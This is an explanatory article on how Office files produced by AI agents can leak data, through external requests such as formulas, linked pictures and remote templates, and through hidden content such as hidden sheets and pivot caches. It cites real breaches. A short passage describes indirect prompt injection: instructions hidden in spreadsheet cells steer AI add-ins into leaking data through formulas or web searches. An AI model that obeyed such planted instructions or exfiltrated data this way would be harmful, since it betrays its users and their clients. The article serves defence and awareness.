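# Office files written by AI agents as covert data channels

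## What is inside an Office file, and how does an AI agent write one?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code runner. Since the autumn of 2025, the large AI companies have offered agents that produce finished spreadsheets, Word documents and slide decks. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced the feature for Claude on 9 September 2025. Microsoft introduced agents for its own Office programs that November. OpenAI added a ChatGPT panel to Excel in March 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations*, 2026) and made it generally available two months later.

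People open the Office files that AI agents write, send them to clients and publish them. Such a file can leak data by making the program that opens it contact an outside server, or by carrying data that its reader does not see. Both methods depend on how Office stores a document, which is quite different from how the document looks on screen.

### An archive of linked files

A .docx, .xlsx or .pptx file is a ZIP archive with many smaller files inside. The format is Office Open XML (OOXML), the Office default since 2007. Its specification is more than 5,000 pages long, according to *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026). Looking inside a file takes no special software. Ecma International, which first standardized the format, suggests in its guide *Office Open XML Overview* (2008) adding ".zip" to the file's name on Windows and double-clicking.

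Each file in the archive is called a part. In a Word document, one part holds the body text, while styles, settings, comments, footnotes and pictures have their own parts. A workbook has a part for each worksheet, and a slide deck has one for each slide. Another part holds metadata, or data about the file, such as its author, company, dates and the software that made it. *Annex G Open Packaging Conventions (Informative)*, a summary of the packaging rules by the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, lists the standard metadata fields, all of which are optional, including the creator, the last person to modify the file, the time of the last printing and the revision number.

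Relationship files link the parts together. Each entry in one has an identifier, a type, a target and, optionally, a mode, which is either internal or external. The program that opens the file uses the type to decide what to do with the target. The default mode is internal, which means the target is another part of the same archive, such as a picture on a slide. An entry whose mode is external is called an external reference, and it points to something outside the archive, such as a web page or a picture, workbook or template on a server.

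OpenOffice's *OOXML/Open Packaging Conventions (OPC)* shows how an ordinary hyperlink is stored. The XML of the document body contains the clickable words and a short identifier, while the relationship file contains the address, marked as external. Someone who reads the document, or even the XML of its body, will not see the address. Office programs open a hyperlink only when someone clicks it, but they follow some other external references automatically.

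### One cell, three stored things

What a file stores for a spreadsheet cell can be very different from what the page shows. The cell for a budget total, for example, holds a formula that adds up the lines above it. The file also stores the formula's last calculated result, called a cached value, which saves time when the workbook opens, as Microsoft's *Working with Formulas* explains. The cell also has an index number that points to a display format in a separate part of the file, the style sheet. Li describes a common format that makes Excel divide a number by one thousand before showing it, so a cached value of 1,000,000 appears as $1,000.

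Number formats and cached results both have ordinary uses. Finance departments often show figures in thousands, and the file format caches formula results because Ecma International wanted simple programs with no formula engine to be able to use a workbook. But different programs can read different layers of the same cell as its content. Excel recalculates the formula and applies the number format. An extractor, which is software that turns an Office file into plain text for a search index, a scanner or an AI model, may pass on the cached number with no format. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid workbook in which Excel shows 57,299 and an extractor reports 92,874.

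The Python library openpyxl, widely used for Excel files, can put a formula in a cell but never evaluates it, according to openpyxl's *Simple Formualae*. When it reads a workbook, it returns either the formula or the value that Excel last stored, according to openpyxl's *Tutorial*. A workbook written by such a library therefore contains formulas without results. Unless the agent first runs the workbook through a spreadsheet program, the formulas are calculated for the first time on the recipient's computer.

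Stored content can also differ from what is displayed outside individual cells. Word can hide text and Excel can hide rows or sheets, but the data stays in the file. OOXML also lets a file hold several versions of the same content, so that older programs can display a substitute for features they don't support. Ecma International's overview identified the privacy risk in 2008. If a user edits one version and an old one remains, the file still contains information the user believes is deleted. The overview left each application to remove the old versions or update them to match.

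### Three ways to write the file

AI products write Office files in different ways, and the method determines what the agent can read and how much of its work the user can watch.

An add-in puts the agent in a side panel of Excel, Word or PowerPoint, where it edits the open document. Microsoft's *Requesting permissions for API use in content and task pane add-ins* lists five permission levels, and every add-in must declare one. The lowest level gives the add-in access to little beyond its own settings, and the highest lets it read and write the document. The store listing for OpenAI's *ChatGPT* states that the add-in can read and change the document and send data over the internet. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, that add-in can access the cells, formulas and tab structure of the open workbook. When Anthropic's add-ins work across several programs, they can also use only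 files that are currently open.

That limit applies to little besides Office files. Claude for Excel also accepts connectors, which bring in material from the user's other tools, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* describes web search and connected apps. Microsoft's Copilot has much the same access, though it is not an add-in. Its agent features became generally available in April 2026 (Microsoft, *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available*, 2026). According to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*, it edits the workbook directly, fetches information from the web and searches the user's work files.

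The side panel shows the user more of the edits than any other route. Claude highlights every cell it changes, warns before overwriting data, and can show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow an action before it happens. If the user turns on logging, Claude also records its actions in a new tab in the workbook. Anyone who receives the file also receives the log, unless somebody has deleted that tab.

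The data the panel sends to the vendor is harder to see. Pluto Security, which sells protection for AI tools, monitored the traffic from the Claude add-ins. Its researchers planted five marker values in a Word document and asked Claude to multiply 47 by 23. All five markers went to Anthropic with the question, because the Word add-in sent the document's full text with every prompt. The Excel add-in sent only sheet names and dimensions until a question required cell contents. Anthropic told Pluto that the add-ins were working as designed. Pluto has a commercial interest in the finding, but anyone with the same browser tools can repeat the test.

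Other agents write code in a sandbox, a closed computing environment separate from the user's machine. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes how the model writes and runs Python or JavaScript, using common packages to build the document, which the user then downloads or saves to Google Drive. The agent can read what the user typed and uploaded, the files in the user's project, and any connected source. The user gets summaries of the agent's actions and can review what it did in the sandbox, though this requires reading code. Network access is a setting, but Anthropic's page is inconsistent about the default on the Team plan. It lists access as off in one place and as open to software repositories in another, so owners concerned about this should check the setting.

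Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents are cloud assistants that save files straight to shared storage. They take a request in a chat window and can draw on the web, SharePoint files, emails and Teams chats, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents*. Microsoft explains in its instructions for the agents that the user sees a read-only preview beside the chat and the finished file goes to the user's OneDrive. To make detailed edits, the user has to open the file in the Office program itself.

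*Introducing Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Kulkarni, 2025) describes an agent that runs in a locked container with no direct internet access and reaches company data through controlled interfaces. The agent produces an intermediate draft, and real copies of Word, Excel or PowerPoint running without a screen turn it into the final file. Kulkarni contrasts this with AI generators that stitch XML together, and writes that the Office-based method keeps out unsafe elements such as macros and external links. This is plausible because Office itself controls what goes into the archive, but it is a vendor's claim and the post reports no test of it.

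In this last route, the agent reads from the most sources and the user sees the least of its work. An add-in user can compare the workbook before and after the agent's edits, but someone who asks a chat window for ten slides has no earlier version to compare them with. The slides may also be based on emails the user had forgotten about.

### The file as the way out

Computer security researchers were studying part of this problem, called the confinement problem, long before there were AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a borrowed program, or "service", from passing a customer's private data to the service's owner. A customer can detect a service that does its job badly from its wrong answers, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

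Lampson sorted the escape routes into three groups. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. The service's owner must get a copy of the bill, and the service could encode the customer's data in it. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load a program puts on the computer, which another program can measure.

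An Office document is most like Lampson's bill, because its purpose is to carry information out. Lampson might have classed data hidden in a deliverable under legitimate channels, but security researchers now use the term "covert channel" more loosely and count storage channels too. In this broad sense, a covert channel is a path by which information leaves a system unnoticed, through something not meant to carry it. The text on a document's pages is not a covert channel, even if it includes a sentence that should never have been there. The term fits the parts of the file that the reader does not see, and the side effects of opening it. The main side effect is the outbound request, a network request that a program makes because of something in the file and that can carry data with it.

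Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could limit the data leaked through them to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating the leak would take more far-reaching measures. The Office file format has a 5,000-page specification, so it leaves much more room for hidden data than a bill does.

The comparison also shows that running the agent without network access, a common safeguard, does not stop data from leaving in the finished file. According to Anthropic's page on file creation, switching the network off prevents data from leaving the sandbox even if something goes wrong, except through connectors, which keep their own connections. That seems fair as a description of the sandbox's network traffic, but the user still downloads the file and opens it on a laptop that is online and has none of the sandbox's restrictions. If something in the file causes an outbound request, the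 request comes from the laptop. Hidden content needs no request because it travels with the file.

The trust boundary is the point past which the owner of the data no longer controls who reads it. A workbook in its author's private OneDrive folder has normally not crossed it, but emailing the workbook to a client takes it across, and cleaning the original afterwards will not clean the client's copy. An outbound request can also take data across the boundary while the file stays inside the company, for example when a colleague opens the workbook and the request goes to a server that the company does not run.

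### Attack, misjudgment and defaults

In Lampson's scenario, the customer had to suspect only the owner of the service. With agents, data can end up in the wrong place for at least three reasons, two of which involve no adversary.

An attacker may be steering the agent, usually through indirect prompt injection, in which the agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. In its guide to Claude for Excel, Anthropic warns that such instructions can hide in the cells, formulas or comments of a downloaded template or a vendor's file. In testing, Anthropic found edge cases in which the add-in could be manipulated into giving away sensitive information through formulas, web searches or file access. Outside researchers have also disclosed attacks on AI document tools. Anthropic advises using the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets, which is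 hard in finance, the product's main market, because much of the work there starts with somebody else's spreadsheet.

The agent can also misjudge what to include. Suppose a consultant asks for a client presentation, the agent searches the consultant's email for background, and an internal profit margin ends up in the speaker notes. Nobody meant any harm and the agent stayed within its permissions, but those permissions covered information the client shouldn't see. Microsoft tells users to review generated files before sharing them, and Anthropic advises against using Claude for Excel for final client deliverables without human review. Both companies rely on the reviewer as the safeguard, but the reviewer will normally be looking at the default view.

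The third cause is ordinary software defaults, which are much older than AI. A program may fill in the author's name. A workbook that takes figures from another workbook can keep a cached copy of them, so that it still works when the source is unavailable. openpyxl has a setting that controls whether it keeps these copies when it saves a file. If an agent's code doesn't specify the setting, the library uses its default, and neither the agent nor its user has decided whether to keep the copies.

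A reader may not be able to tell from the finished file which of these happened. A hidden sheet full of client names looks much the same whether an injected instruction put it there, the agent thought it would be useful, or it came along with last year's template. But these causes need different remedies. A detector for injected instructions will not remove an author's name from the metadata, and stripping the metadata will not remove a confidential profit margin from the speaker notes.

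## Which parts of an Office file can contact an outside server?

Nearly every feature that makes an Office program contact a server has an ordinary use. A price list shows photos from a manufacturer's website, a budget takes figures from another department's workbook, and a letter loads the current letterhead from a company server. Microsoft calls such material external content, and its *Block or unblock external content in Office documents* explains how attackers use it to collect information.

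The simplest method is a web beacon. Someone sends out a workbook that links to a picture on the sender's server. When the recipient opens the workbook, Excel downloads the picture, and the sender can see from the server's records that someone opened the file, and when. The request also reveals the computer's IP address, as Microsoft's *Plan external content settings in the 2007 Office system* warned, and often the name and version of the program.

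The information a request leaks depends largely on its address. A fixed address reveals little more than that someone opened the file, though a different address in each copy also shows whose copy it was. A spreadsheet formula can build an address from cell contents, and the request then carries those contents to the server. Some other features can send login data or query a database with the reader's permissions.

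### A search through the specifications

In *Office Document Security and Privacy*, Müller, Ising and colleagues (2020) looked for dangerous features of this kind in OOXML and its main rival, the Open Document Format (ODF), which LibreOffice uses. Liu and colleagues describe the method as systematically reading both specifications for features that are dangerous by design. Programming errors were not the main target, so ordinary bug fixes don't make most of the findings obsolete. The ODF specification, which Müller and colleagues put at 800 pages, is far shorter than the OOXML one, partly because it borrows other standards, such as XForms, a standard for interactive forms.

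The attacker in the study only has to get someone to open a document. The researchers sorted the possible consequences into five classes:

- Denial of service: a small file expands to as much as a thousand times its size when a program unpacks it, and ties up the computer.
- Invasion of privacy: the document contacts the attacker's server when someone opens it, or contains metadata it didn't need.
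- Information disclosure: the document sends out values that the reader types into it, pulls in files from the reader's disk, or gives away login data.
- Data manipulation: the document writes to files on the reader's computer, or shows different content in different programs.
- Code execution: the document runs a program of the attacker's choice, for example through macros.

Microsoft Office and LibreOffice were both vulnerable to every class, but not every feature could be exploited in both programs. Writing to files through XForms, for instance, was a problem only in LibreOffice, where a single click could let the attacker run code.

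A spreadsheet can leak data that the victim enters after receiving it, by sending the entries to the attacker's server. This leak is easy to overlook. For example, a client that enters its own costs in a supplier's pricing model could leak them this way. Checking the workbook for confidential data before it was sent would not prevent this, because the client's costs weren't in it yet. Only a check for features that contact a server would help.

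### Formulas that fetch from the web

Excel's WEBSERVICE function puts the reply from an online service, such as an exchange rate, into a cell. Microsoft's *WEBSERVICE function* lists it for Excel 2016 and later. The function relies on parts of Windows, so it returns no results on a Mac, and Microsoft does not support it in Excel for the web.

According to Microsoft's developer reference, the function sends a GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page. Any workbook data sent with the request must therefore be in the address, which Microsoft limits to 2,048 characters. That is about 300 words of English, far too little for a large workbook but enough for the main figures of a forecast or a short list of clients.

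IMAGE, a newer Excel function, shows a picture from a web address inside a cell, for example in an inventory or product list. Microsoft's *IMAGE function* lists it as available in Microsoft 365 and Excel 2024, including the Mac versions, and on iPhones and Android phones. The address must use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. Excel won't show a picture that requires a login, and it blocks addresses that redirect elsewhere. These limits don't restrict what the address contains, and a formula can take the address from another cell. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* describes how security researchers manipulated AI assistants into inserting formulas of this type and reported the problem to the vendors.

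Both functions can make a request when someone enters the formula and when Excel recalculates it. Opening the workbook may cause another. In the forum post *IMAGE function is #BLOCKED! on macOS*, andrey-andrey (2024) reported that Excel keeps a copy of the picture once it has loaded. The same user had a formula that fetched a new picture every time the workbook was opened on Windows, but Excel for Mac blocked it. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the same workbook can behave differently on two computers.

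Opening the file matters more when an AI agent has written the workbook with a library such as openpyxl, which doesn't calculate formulas. The first request then comes from the recipient's computer, if its settings allow it, so monitoring the agent's network traffic would not reveal it.

Google Sheets has five functions that show a warning because they exchange data with outside parties: IMPORTHTML (web tables), IMPORTXML (structured data), IMPORTFEED (news feeds), IMPORTDATA (data files) and its own version of IMAGE (pictures). According to Google's *Learn more about Import functions*, IMPORTDATA, IMPORTHTML and IMPORTXML check for updates every hour while the spreadsheet is open, even if nothing has changed, but reopening or refreshing it does not trigger a check. A request from Sheets is therefore a poor sign of when somebody looked at the file. A request can still carry new data, because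 a change in the cells that supply the address can trigger another one.

Besides ordinary hyperlinks, Excel and Sheets have a HYPERLINK formula, which also needs a click but can build its address from cell contents. PromptArmor therefore counts it as a possible leak. The reader sees a harmless label, and clicking it sends whatever the formula put in the address.

### Formulas in plain CSV files

A CSV ("comma-separated values") file is a table in plain text, with no parts, relationships or styles. Spreadsheet programs still interpret a cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula, so a CSV file can carry an attack even though people often regard the format as the safe way to move data. *CSV Injection*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, describes this attack, also called formula injection.

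The attack usually starts on a website. A visitor types a formula into a form field, such as the one for a name, and the site stores it as text. Later an employee exports the customer list as a CSV file and opens it in a spreadsheet program, which runs the formula. OWASP lists three uses: exploiting flaws in the spreadsheet software, taking advantage of people's habit of ignoring warnings on files from their own website, and sending out the contents of that spreadsheet or others that are open.

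Willison (2017), in *The Absurdly Underestimated Dangers of CSV Injection*, wrote that import formulas in a CSV file could silently leak the rest of a sheet in both Google Sheets and Excel. The example uses IMPORTXML, a Google Sheets function whose closest Excel equivalent is WEBSERVICE. Google Sheets now blocks such formulas until an editor of the spreadsheet allows them, so they can no longer leak data silently there. According to Poehnelt, Google made the change to prevent unauthorized access to outside data sources, and it disrupted programs that build PDF reports from Sheets.

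Software makers keep making this mistake. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed 440 vulnerabilities by July 2026, including one in the administration portal of Netskope, a security software company. An AI agent that turns survey answers or support tickets into a CSV file can pass on a stranger's formula just as these export functions do.

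### Linked pictures and tracking documents

Word, Excel and PowerPoint can all show a picture by linking to it instead of storing it in the file. Linking keeps the file small and lets the picture's owner update it. Suppose an agent adds a client's logo to a slide deck that the client isn't meant to see. The agent can copy the logo into the file or link to it on the client's website. The slide looks the same either way, but if the logo is linked, PowerPoint may request it from the client's server each time someone opens the deck. The client can use these requests to count the deck's readers.

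The request normally goes out when the file opens. The security company Kaspersky examined a malicious document with one kind of linked picture and reported on its research site, Securelist, that Word followed the link when the document opened. A setting in the document kept the downloaded picture from being saved in the file. Word for Windows and Office for iOS and Android supported this kind of linked picture. LibreOffice and OpenOffice did not, though LibreOffice does load other kinds of remote picture.

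Linked sound and video work in a similar way. Microsoft describes a presentation with a linked media object that plays and runs a malicious script when PowerPoint opens the file. Whether linked content loads can depend on the program's default settings. PowerPoint 2007 already left linked pictures from outside computers blank unless someone changed a setting.

Defenders use the same mechanism. Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst, produces Word and Excel files that alert their owner when someone opens them. A company can give such a file a tempting name and leave it in a folder that no employee has a reason to search, so an alert suggests an intruder. The file works like a web beacon, but it is harmless and contains no stolen data.

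The alert doesn't reliably show whether someone opened the file. It won't go off if the reader is offline or their program blocks the request, and it can go off when software converts the file without a person opening it. *PT-2026-38382 · Go · Github.Com/Gotenberg/Gotenberg/V8*, a May 2026 vulnerability report from Positive Technologies, describes this happening in Gotenberg, a service that converts documents to PDF with LibreOffice. Converting one .docx file caused three requests to an outside server, which included the exact versions of LibreOffice and its encryption library.

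Converting an Office file on a server can also be more dangerous than opening it on a laptop. The server may be able to reach internal services that the document's author cannot, and Positive Technologies warns that those services' responses can end up in the finished PDF. AI systems are exposed too, since Liu and colleagues list LibreOffice among the tools that turn Office files into text for language models.

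### Other workbooks and databases

A workbook link takes a value from a cell in another workbook, so a group budget can, for example, update from its departments' budgets. Excel contacts the source when it updates the links, which can happen when the file is opened, and by default it prompts the user before an automatic update. Whoever runs the server that hosts the source workbook can see the request. The Google Sheets equivalent, IMPORTRANGE, works only if the user has permission to view the source spreadsheet, according to Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets*.

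A data connection links a workbook to a database, usually so that a report shows current figures. Microsoft warns that an attacker without access to a database can send a workbook to someone who has access. When the recipient opens the workbook, Excel runs the connection's query with the recipient's credentials and can read or change data without their knowledge. This is worse than a web beacon because the exposed data need not be in the file. By default, Excel asks before it activates a connection, so the attack works only if the recipient agrees or a company has loosened the setting.

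Some connections run without anyone opening the file. Connected Sheets, which brings data from Google's BigQuery database service into a spreadsheet, can refresh on a schedule, and Google (2021) added hourly refreshes. The query goes to a database the company set up, so it doesn't normally leak data. But after the owner has checked the spreadsheet and shared it with someone outside the company, a refresh can put new data into it.

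Excel's linked data types also contact an outside server, though they are a smaller concern. A user can turn the word "Microsoft" in a cell into a company record, and Excel then fetches facts about the company from an online source. Microsoft currently provides the data, so it learns which companies or places the user is looking up. That is trivial for most spreadsheets but might matter for a list of takeover candidates.

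### Remote templates

A Word document can take its styles and layout from a template stored elsewhere, so a company that changes its letterhead has to edit only one file. Word fetches the template when it loads the document, without the user clicking a link.

Attackers have used this feature for years. *Template Injection* (2018, last updated May 2026) is an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. It lists a dozen groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have used the feature, including the Russian group APT28 and a North Korean campaign that used fake job offers. Most used it to bring in malicious code. The emailed document contains only a reference to the template that holds the code, so a scanner that checks the document for macros finds none.

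The request can also leak login data. If the template's address points to a server that requires a login, Windows may try to log in automatically, which MITRE calls forced authentication. The attacker then receives a hash, a scrambled value derived from the password. Müller and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a modern graphics processor needs two and a half hours to recover an eight-character password from the newer type of hash that Windows uses, and they considered the older types broken. An attacker may also be able to use the hash without recovering the password, depending on the company's security policy.

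MITRE records that the groups DarkHydrus and Dragonfly used Word documents for forced authentication. It also notes that turning off macros, the usual advice against malicious documents, may not prevent this, because the login attempt needs no macro.

Another entry is closer to the case of a company sending out its own files. The Gamaredon group can insert malicious macros or remote templates into existing documents on a computer it has broken into. The recipient then gets a real document from its real author, with one reference added. An AI agent that starts from last year's proposal could copy such a reference along with the layout.

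### Linked objects, fields, macros and scripts

Office has other ways to bring in outside material, many of them old. Object linking and embedding (OLE) lets a Word report show a chart that stays in an Excel file. Word fields are placeholders that Word fills in, sometimes with the contents of another file. Real-time data servers supply Excel with changing figures such as share prices. Microsoft lists linked OLE files, real-time data servers, linked style sheets and color themes among the content that Office blocks. The program fetches the material when the file opens or when someone updates it, depending on the feature and the settings.

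A linked object can point to the reader's own disk as well as to a server. Müller and colleagues classed this as information disclosure because the document can pull in a local file its author has never seen. Dynamic Data Exchange, an older Microsoft method for passing data between programs, can start another program and send data out of Excel. Microsoft advises against allowing this and leaves it off by default.

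Macros are small programs inside a document that automate repetitive work. *Oops... Code Execution and Content Spoofing* (2022), a study of signatures in ODF files, notes that macros can also read the file system, start other programs, and download and run software. A macro can start when the user opens the document or clicks something in it, and it can then send out nearly anything the user's account can read. Ordinary .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files cannot store macros, which Office keeps in separate formats such as .docm and .xlsm. An agent that delivers the ordinary formats therefore avoids putting macros in the file itself, but the file can still link to a remote template that contains them.

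The cloud versions use scripts instead. According to PromptArmor, Office Scripts in Excel and Apps Script in Google Sheets run with the user's identity and can sometimes contact services outside the document. By default, Google lets Apps Script send data to any web address. The cloud service stores these scripts, so a downloaded .xlsx file doesn't contain them, and they matter mainly when people share the live spreadsheet.

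### What vendors have changed since 2020

Müller and colleagues recommended removing insecure features, making privacy the default, limiting the resources a document can use, and clearing up ambiguities in the formats. Vendors have mostly restricted the insecure features rather than removing them.

LibreOffice has a "stealth mode" that lets only documents from trusted locations fetch remote material, but Müller reported that it failed to block linked pictures in .docx files. LibreOffice's *CVE-2020-12802 remote graphics contained in docx format retrieved in 'stealth mode'* (2020) announced a fix in version 6.4.4, which helped only people who had turned stealth mode on, because it was off by default. The Gotenberg report shows that a 2026 version of LibreOffice could still contact a server during a conversion. Another LibreOffice flaw, disclosed in January 2025, could expose configuration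 data and environment variables, which are system settings that sometimes include credentials. OffSeq, which tracks vulnerabilities, rates the flaw as medium severity, knew of no attacks that used it, and recommends version 24.8.4 or later.

Microsoft has focused on restricting code. It now blocks macros in files from the internet by default. Microsoft acknowledges that for years users could enable them with a click on the notification bar. In April 2025 it introduced a similar block on ActiveX controls, which are small programs embedded in documents. *About “The ActiveX content in this file is blocked” messages* (Brinkmann, 2025) reports that the new message no longer offers a button to enable them. cloudscout.one's *External workbook links to blocked file types will be disabled by default* reposts Microsoft's announcement of a narrower restriction on workbook links.

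Over the same period, Excel gained the IMAGE function, which can send cell contents to a server without a macro. The tighter rules on code do not cover the function, although Excel can block the pictures it loads as external content. A macro ban therefore covers only one row of the following table.

### Features, triggers and data revealed

The table shows what each feature can reveal if the program's settings allow the request. Any web request also reveals when it was made and the IP address of the machine that made it. For a cloud program, that address may belong to the vendor.

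| Feature | What sets off the request | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| WEBSERVICE and IMAGE formulas in Excel | Entering the formula or recalculating it; sometimes opening the file | Use of the file; cell contents if the address includes them |
| Import and IMAGE formulas in Google Sheets | Entering or changing the formula; for three of them, also an hourly check while the sheet is open | Cell contents if the address includes them |
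| Hyperlink or HYPERLINK formula | A click | The click; with a formula, also cell contents |
| Formula in a CSV file | Opening or importing the file in a spreadsheet program | Contents of the sheet, and possibly of other open spreadsheets |
| Linked picture or media | Opening or converting the file | The opening, which copy it was, and often the program's version |
| Link to another workbook | Updating the links, often at opening | Use of the file, to whoever runs the source's server |
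| Data connection | Opening, refreshing or a schedule | The query, and database contents that the reader may access |
| Linked data type in Excel | Creating or updating it | The name or term looked up, to Microsoft |
| Remote template | Opening the document | The opening; sometimes a hash of the reader's password |
| Linked object or field | Opening the file or updating the item | Use of the file; in some cases the contents of local files |
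| Macro or script | Opening, a click or a schedule, once someone has allowed it to run | Potentially anything the user's account can read |

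## What can an Office file carry that its reader does not see?

Even a file that never contacts a server can leak data through hidden content, which is stored in the file but not shown in the program's default view. Most hidden content has an ordinary purpose. For example, a hidden sheet keeps lookup tables out of the way, and speaker notes help the presenter. Hidden content does harm when the sender has forgotten it or never knew it was there. Researchers have also studied data hidden deliberately in a document's structure, but the leaks for which regulators have fined a police force and hospitals involved ordinary features.

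Li counted hidden content in 2,229 ordinary files from a collection of government documents and from national open-data portals. The count excludes empty placeholders and standard template text.

| Format | Hidden content | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Excel (917 files) | Hidden sheet | 6% |
| Excel | Hidden row | 5% |
| Excel | Cell comment | 5% |
| Word (1,000 files) | Hidden text | 7% |
| PowerPoint (312 files) | Speaker notes | 71% |
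| PowerPoint | Text outside the slide area | 5% |
| PowerPoint | Hidden slide | 1% |

These rates depend a good deal on whose files are counted. Liu and colleagues ran similar checks on 4,263 files from other public collections. They found hidden sheets in fewer than 2% of workbooks and hidden text in fewer than 2% of Word documents, though hidden columns were more common. Neither study measured files written by AI agents or counted the copies of data behind pivot tables and charts. Those copies have caused some of the largest leaks.

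### Hidden sheets, rows and names

The recipient of a workbook can usually unhide rows, columns and sheets from a menu. A filter also hides rows that don't match it, and the recipient can clear the filter to see them.

Readers also miss data that nobody has hidden. In *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is hidden* (2025), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the examples of entries far down or far to the right of a spreadsheet, and of extra sheets whose tabs don't fit on the screen. Excel sometimes shows three small dots where those tabs would be.

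In August 2023, a sheet behind those dots exposed the personal details of everyone who worked for the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI). The ICO's *Penalty Notice Police Service of Northern Ireland* (2024) describes how this happened. Someone had asked, under freedom of information law, how many officers the force had at each rank and how many staff at each grade. An employee took a workbook from the personnel system that listed everyone on a single sheet, and added sheets to work out the totals. The employee then deleted every tab on the screen except the finished table, but the original list's tab was off the screen, so the list stayed in the file. It gave each person's surname and initials, rank or grade, job, department, place of work, gender and service number.

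The head of the planning team checked that the table was accurate. A freedom of information officer tried to copy it into a Word letter, couldn't, and decided to send the workbook as a separate file. The communications department approved it. Everyone who looked at the file either missed the three dots or didn't know what they meant.

The workbook was on a public website for about two hours and 20 minutes and identified 9,483 people. Six days later the PSNI said it was confident the list was in the hands of dissident republicans, whose movement includes armed groups hostile to the police. By 30 August, officers and staff had made 3,954 referrals to the emergency group that assessed threats against them. Some told the ICO they needed to move house.

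The ICO set the fine at £5.6 million, then cut it to £750,000 under its policy of reducing fines for public bodies. The staff had followed the force's procedure, which did not include a check for hidden data.

Excel workbooks can also store data in less familiar places. Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks* lists hidden names, which label cells, formulas or values but don't appear in Excel's list of names. It also lists scenarios, which are saved sets of alternative inputs for a calculation. For example, a pricing model sent to a client could include a scenario with the lowest price the seller would accept.

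### Old results and copies of data

A formula's stored result can be out of date if a program changed the inputs without recalculating. This seems to be uncommon, as Liu and colleagues found signs of it in fewer than 2% of workbooks.

Links to other workbooks are a bigger concern because they leave copies of those workbooks' data in the file. The ICO points out that people may wrongly believe that deleting the source also deletes the copy. According to Microsoft, the workbook also stores the names of the source's sheets, and a name such as "Redundancies" could reveal sensitive information by itself.

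Pivot tables store the most hidden data. A pivot table summarizes a long list, for instance by turning a payroll into average pay per department, and Excel saves a copy of the underlying data with it. The reader sees a few averages, but the file may contain every employee's salary, and a recipient may need only a few clicks to get at them. The ICO warns that the table stays connected to its source data even if someone copies it into a new workbook, deletes the source sheet or removes rows and columns from the summary.

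The PSNI's summaries were sometimes pivot tables. In those cases, correctly deleting all the other sheets might still have left the personal data in the file.

Islington Council in London mistakenly released personal data hidden in the pivot tables of three spreadsheets, which it had sent in response to freedom of information requests. According to Pinsent Masons' *'Hidden' personal data disclosures in FOI responses results in £70,000 London council*, the Information Commissioner's Office said that anyone with basic knowledge of Excel could reveal the data.

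A hospital trust in Blackpool exposed far more people through the staff diversity statistics it had to publish each year. The spreadsheets it put online also contained the records behind the statistics. The BBC's *Blackpool hospital trust fined for posting workers' private details online* lists pay scale, National Insurance number, disability, ethnicity, religious belief and sexual orientation among the details of 6,574 employees. Double-clicking the table revealed them. Twenty visitors opened the tables at least 59 times, and unknown people downloaded data.

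The ICO fined the trust £185,000. According to Local Government Lawyer's *NHS trust fined £185k over inadvertent release of confidential data on staff*, the trust was the third organization the ICO had fined for publishing hidden data, after Torbay's hospital trust in 2012 and Islington in 2013.

Excel saves similar copies for slicers and timelines, which are buttons and sliders that filter a pivot table. A workbook can also contain a data model, which combines tables imported from several sources, such as a customer database and a sales system. The file stores these tables, so the recipient can read them without logging in to either system.

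### Changes, comments and data parts in Word

When change tracking is on, Word keeps deleted text in the document and records who deleted it. Comments also include their writers' names. If the user switches to a view without this markup, the page looks final, but the deleted text and comments are still in the file.

In early 2003, the British government published a Word file about Iraq's efforts to conceal its weapons. The dossier became notorious because much of it came from published articles and a student thesis. The Independent reported that the file also contained a log of its last 10 revisions, released by accident, which named the last four people to have worked on it. All four came from a communications unit set up under Alastair Campbell, the prime minister's director of communications. The file predates the .docx format, but tracked changes and comments in a .docx file can still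 identify people in the same way.

Word also has a font setting that hides text. People sometimes make the letters white or place a shape over them instead. The ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is ‘hidden’* (2025) describes both as ineffective ways to protect information, since the recipient can change the color or move the shape.

Custom XML parts are harder to find because they don't themselves appear on the page. They hold structured data for a template or a company's document system. A contract template might keep the client's name, the contract value and an internal risk rating there but display only the name. A field on the page can take its text from the part and also store the last text it displayed. Liu and colleagues show that the two values can differ, so correcting one may leave the old value in the other.

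Pictures can have written descriptions for people who use screen readers. These descriptions are common in ordinary Word files, but most sighted readers never see them. If someone replaces or edits a picture, its old description may remain.

### Notes, cropped pictures and charts in slides

Whether speaker notes are hidden depends on how the reader views the file. Li counts them as hidden because a slide show leaves them out, but Liu and colleagues don't, because PowerPoint has a separate area for them. A manager who approves a deck by watching the slide show may miss notes that the client sees under each slide when opening the file for editing.

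PowerPoint users often drag text boxes, tables and pictures off the edge of a slide to keep them for later. Those objects stay in the file, as do objects that someone has made invisible on the slide. If several people have edited a deck in the cloud, PowerPoint may also store who made changes and when.

Cropping a picture in Word, Excel or PowerPoint normally hides its edges without deleting them. A screenshot cropped to a single graph can still contain the rest of the screen, perhaps an inbox or a list of clients, until someone uses the program's option to delete the cropped areas.

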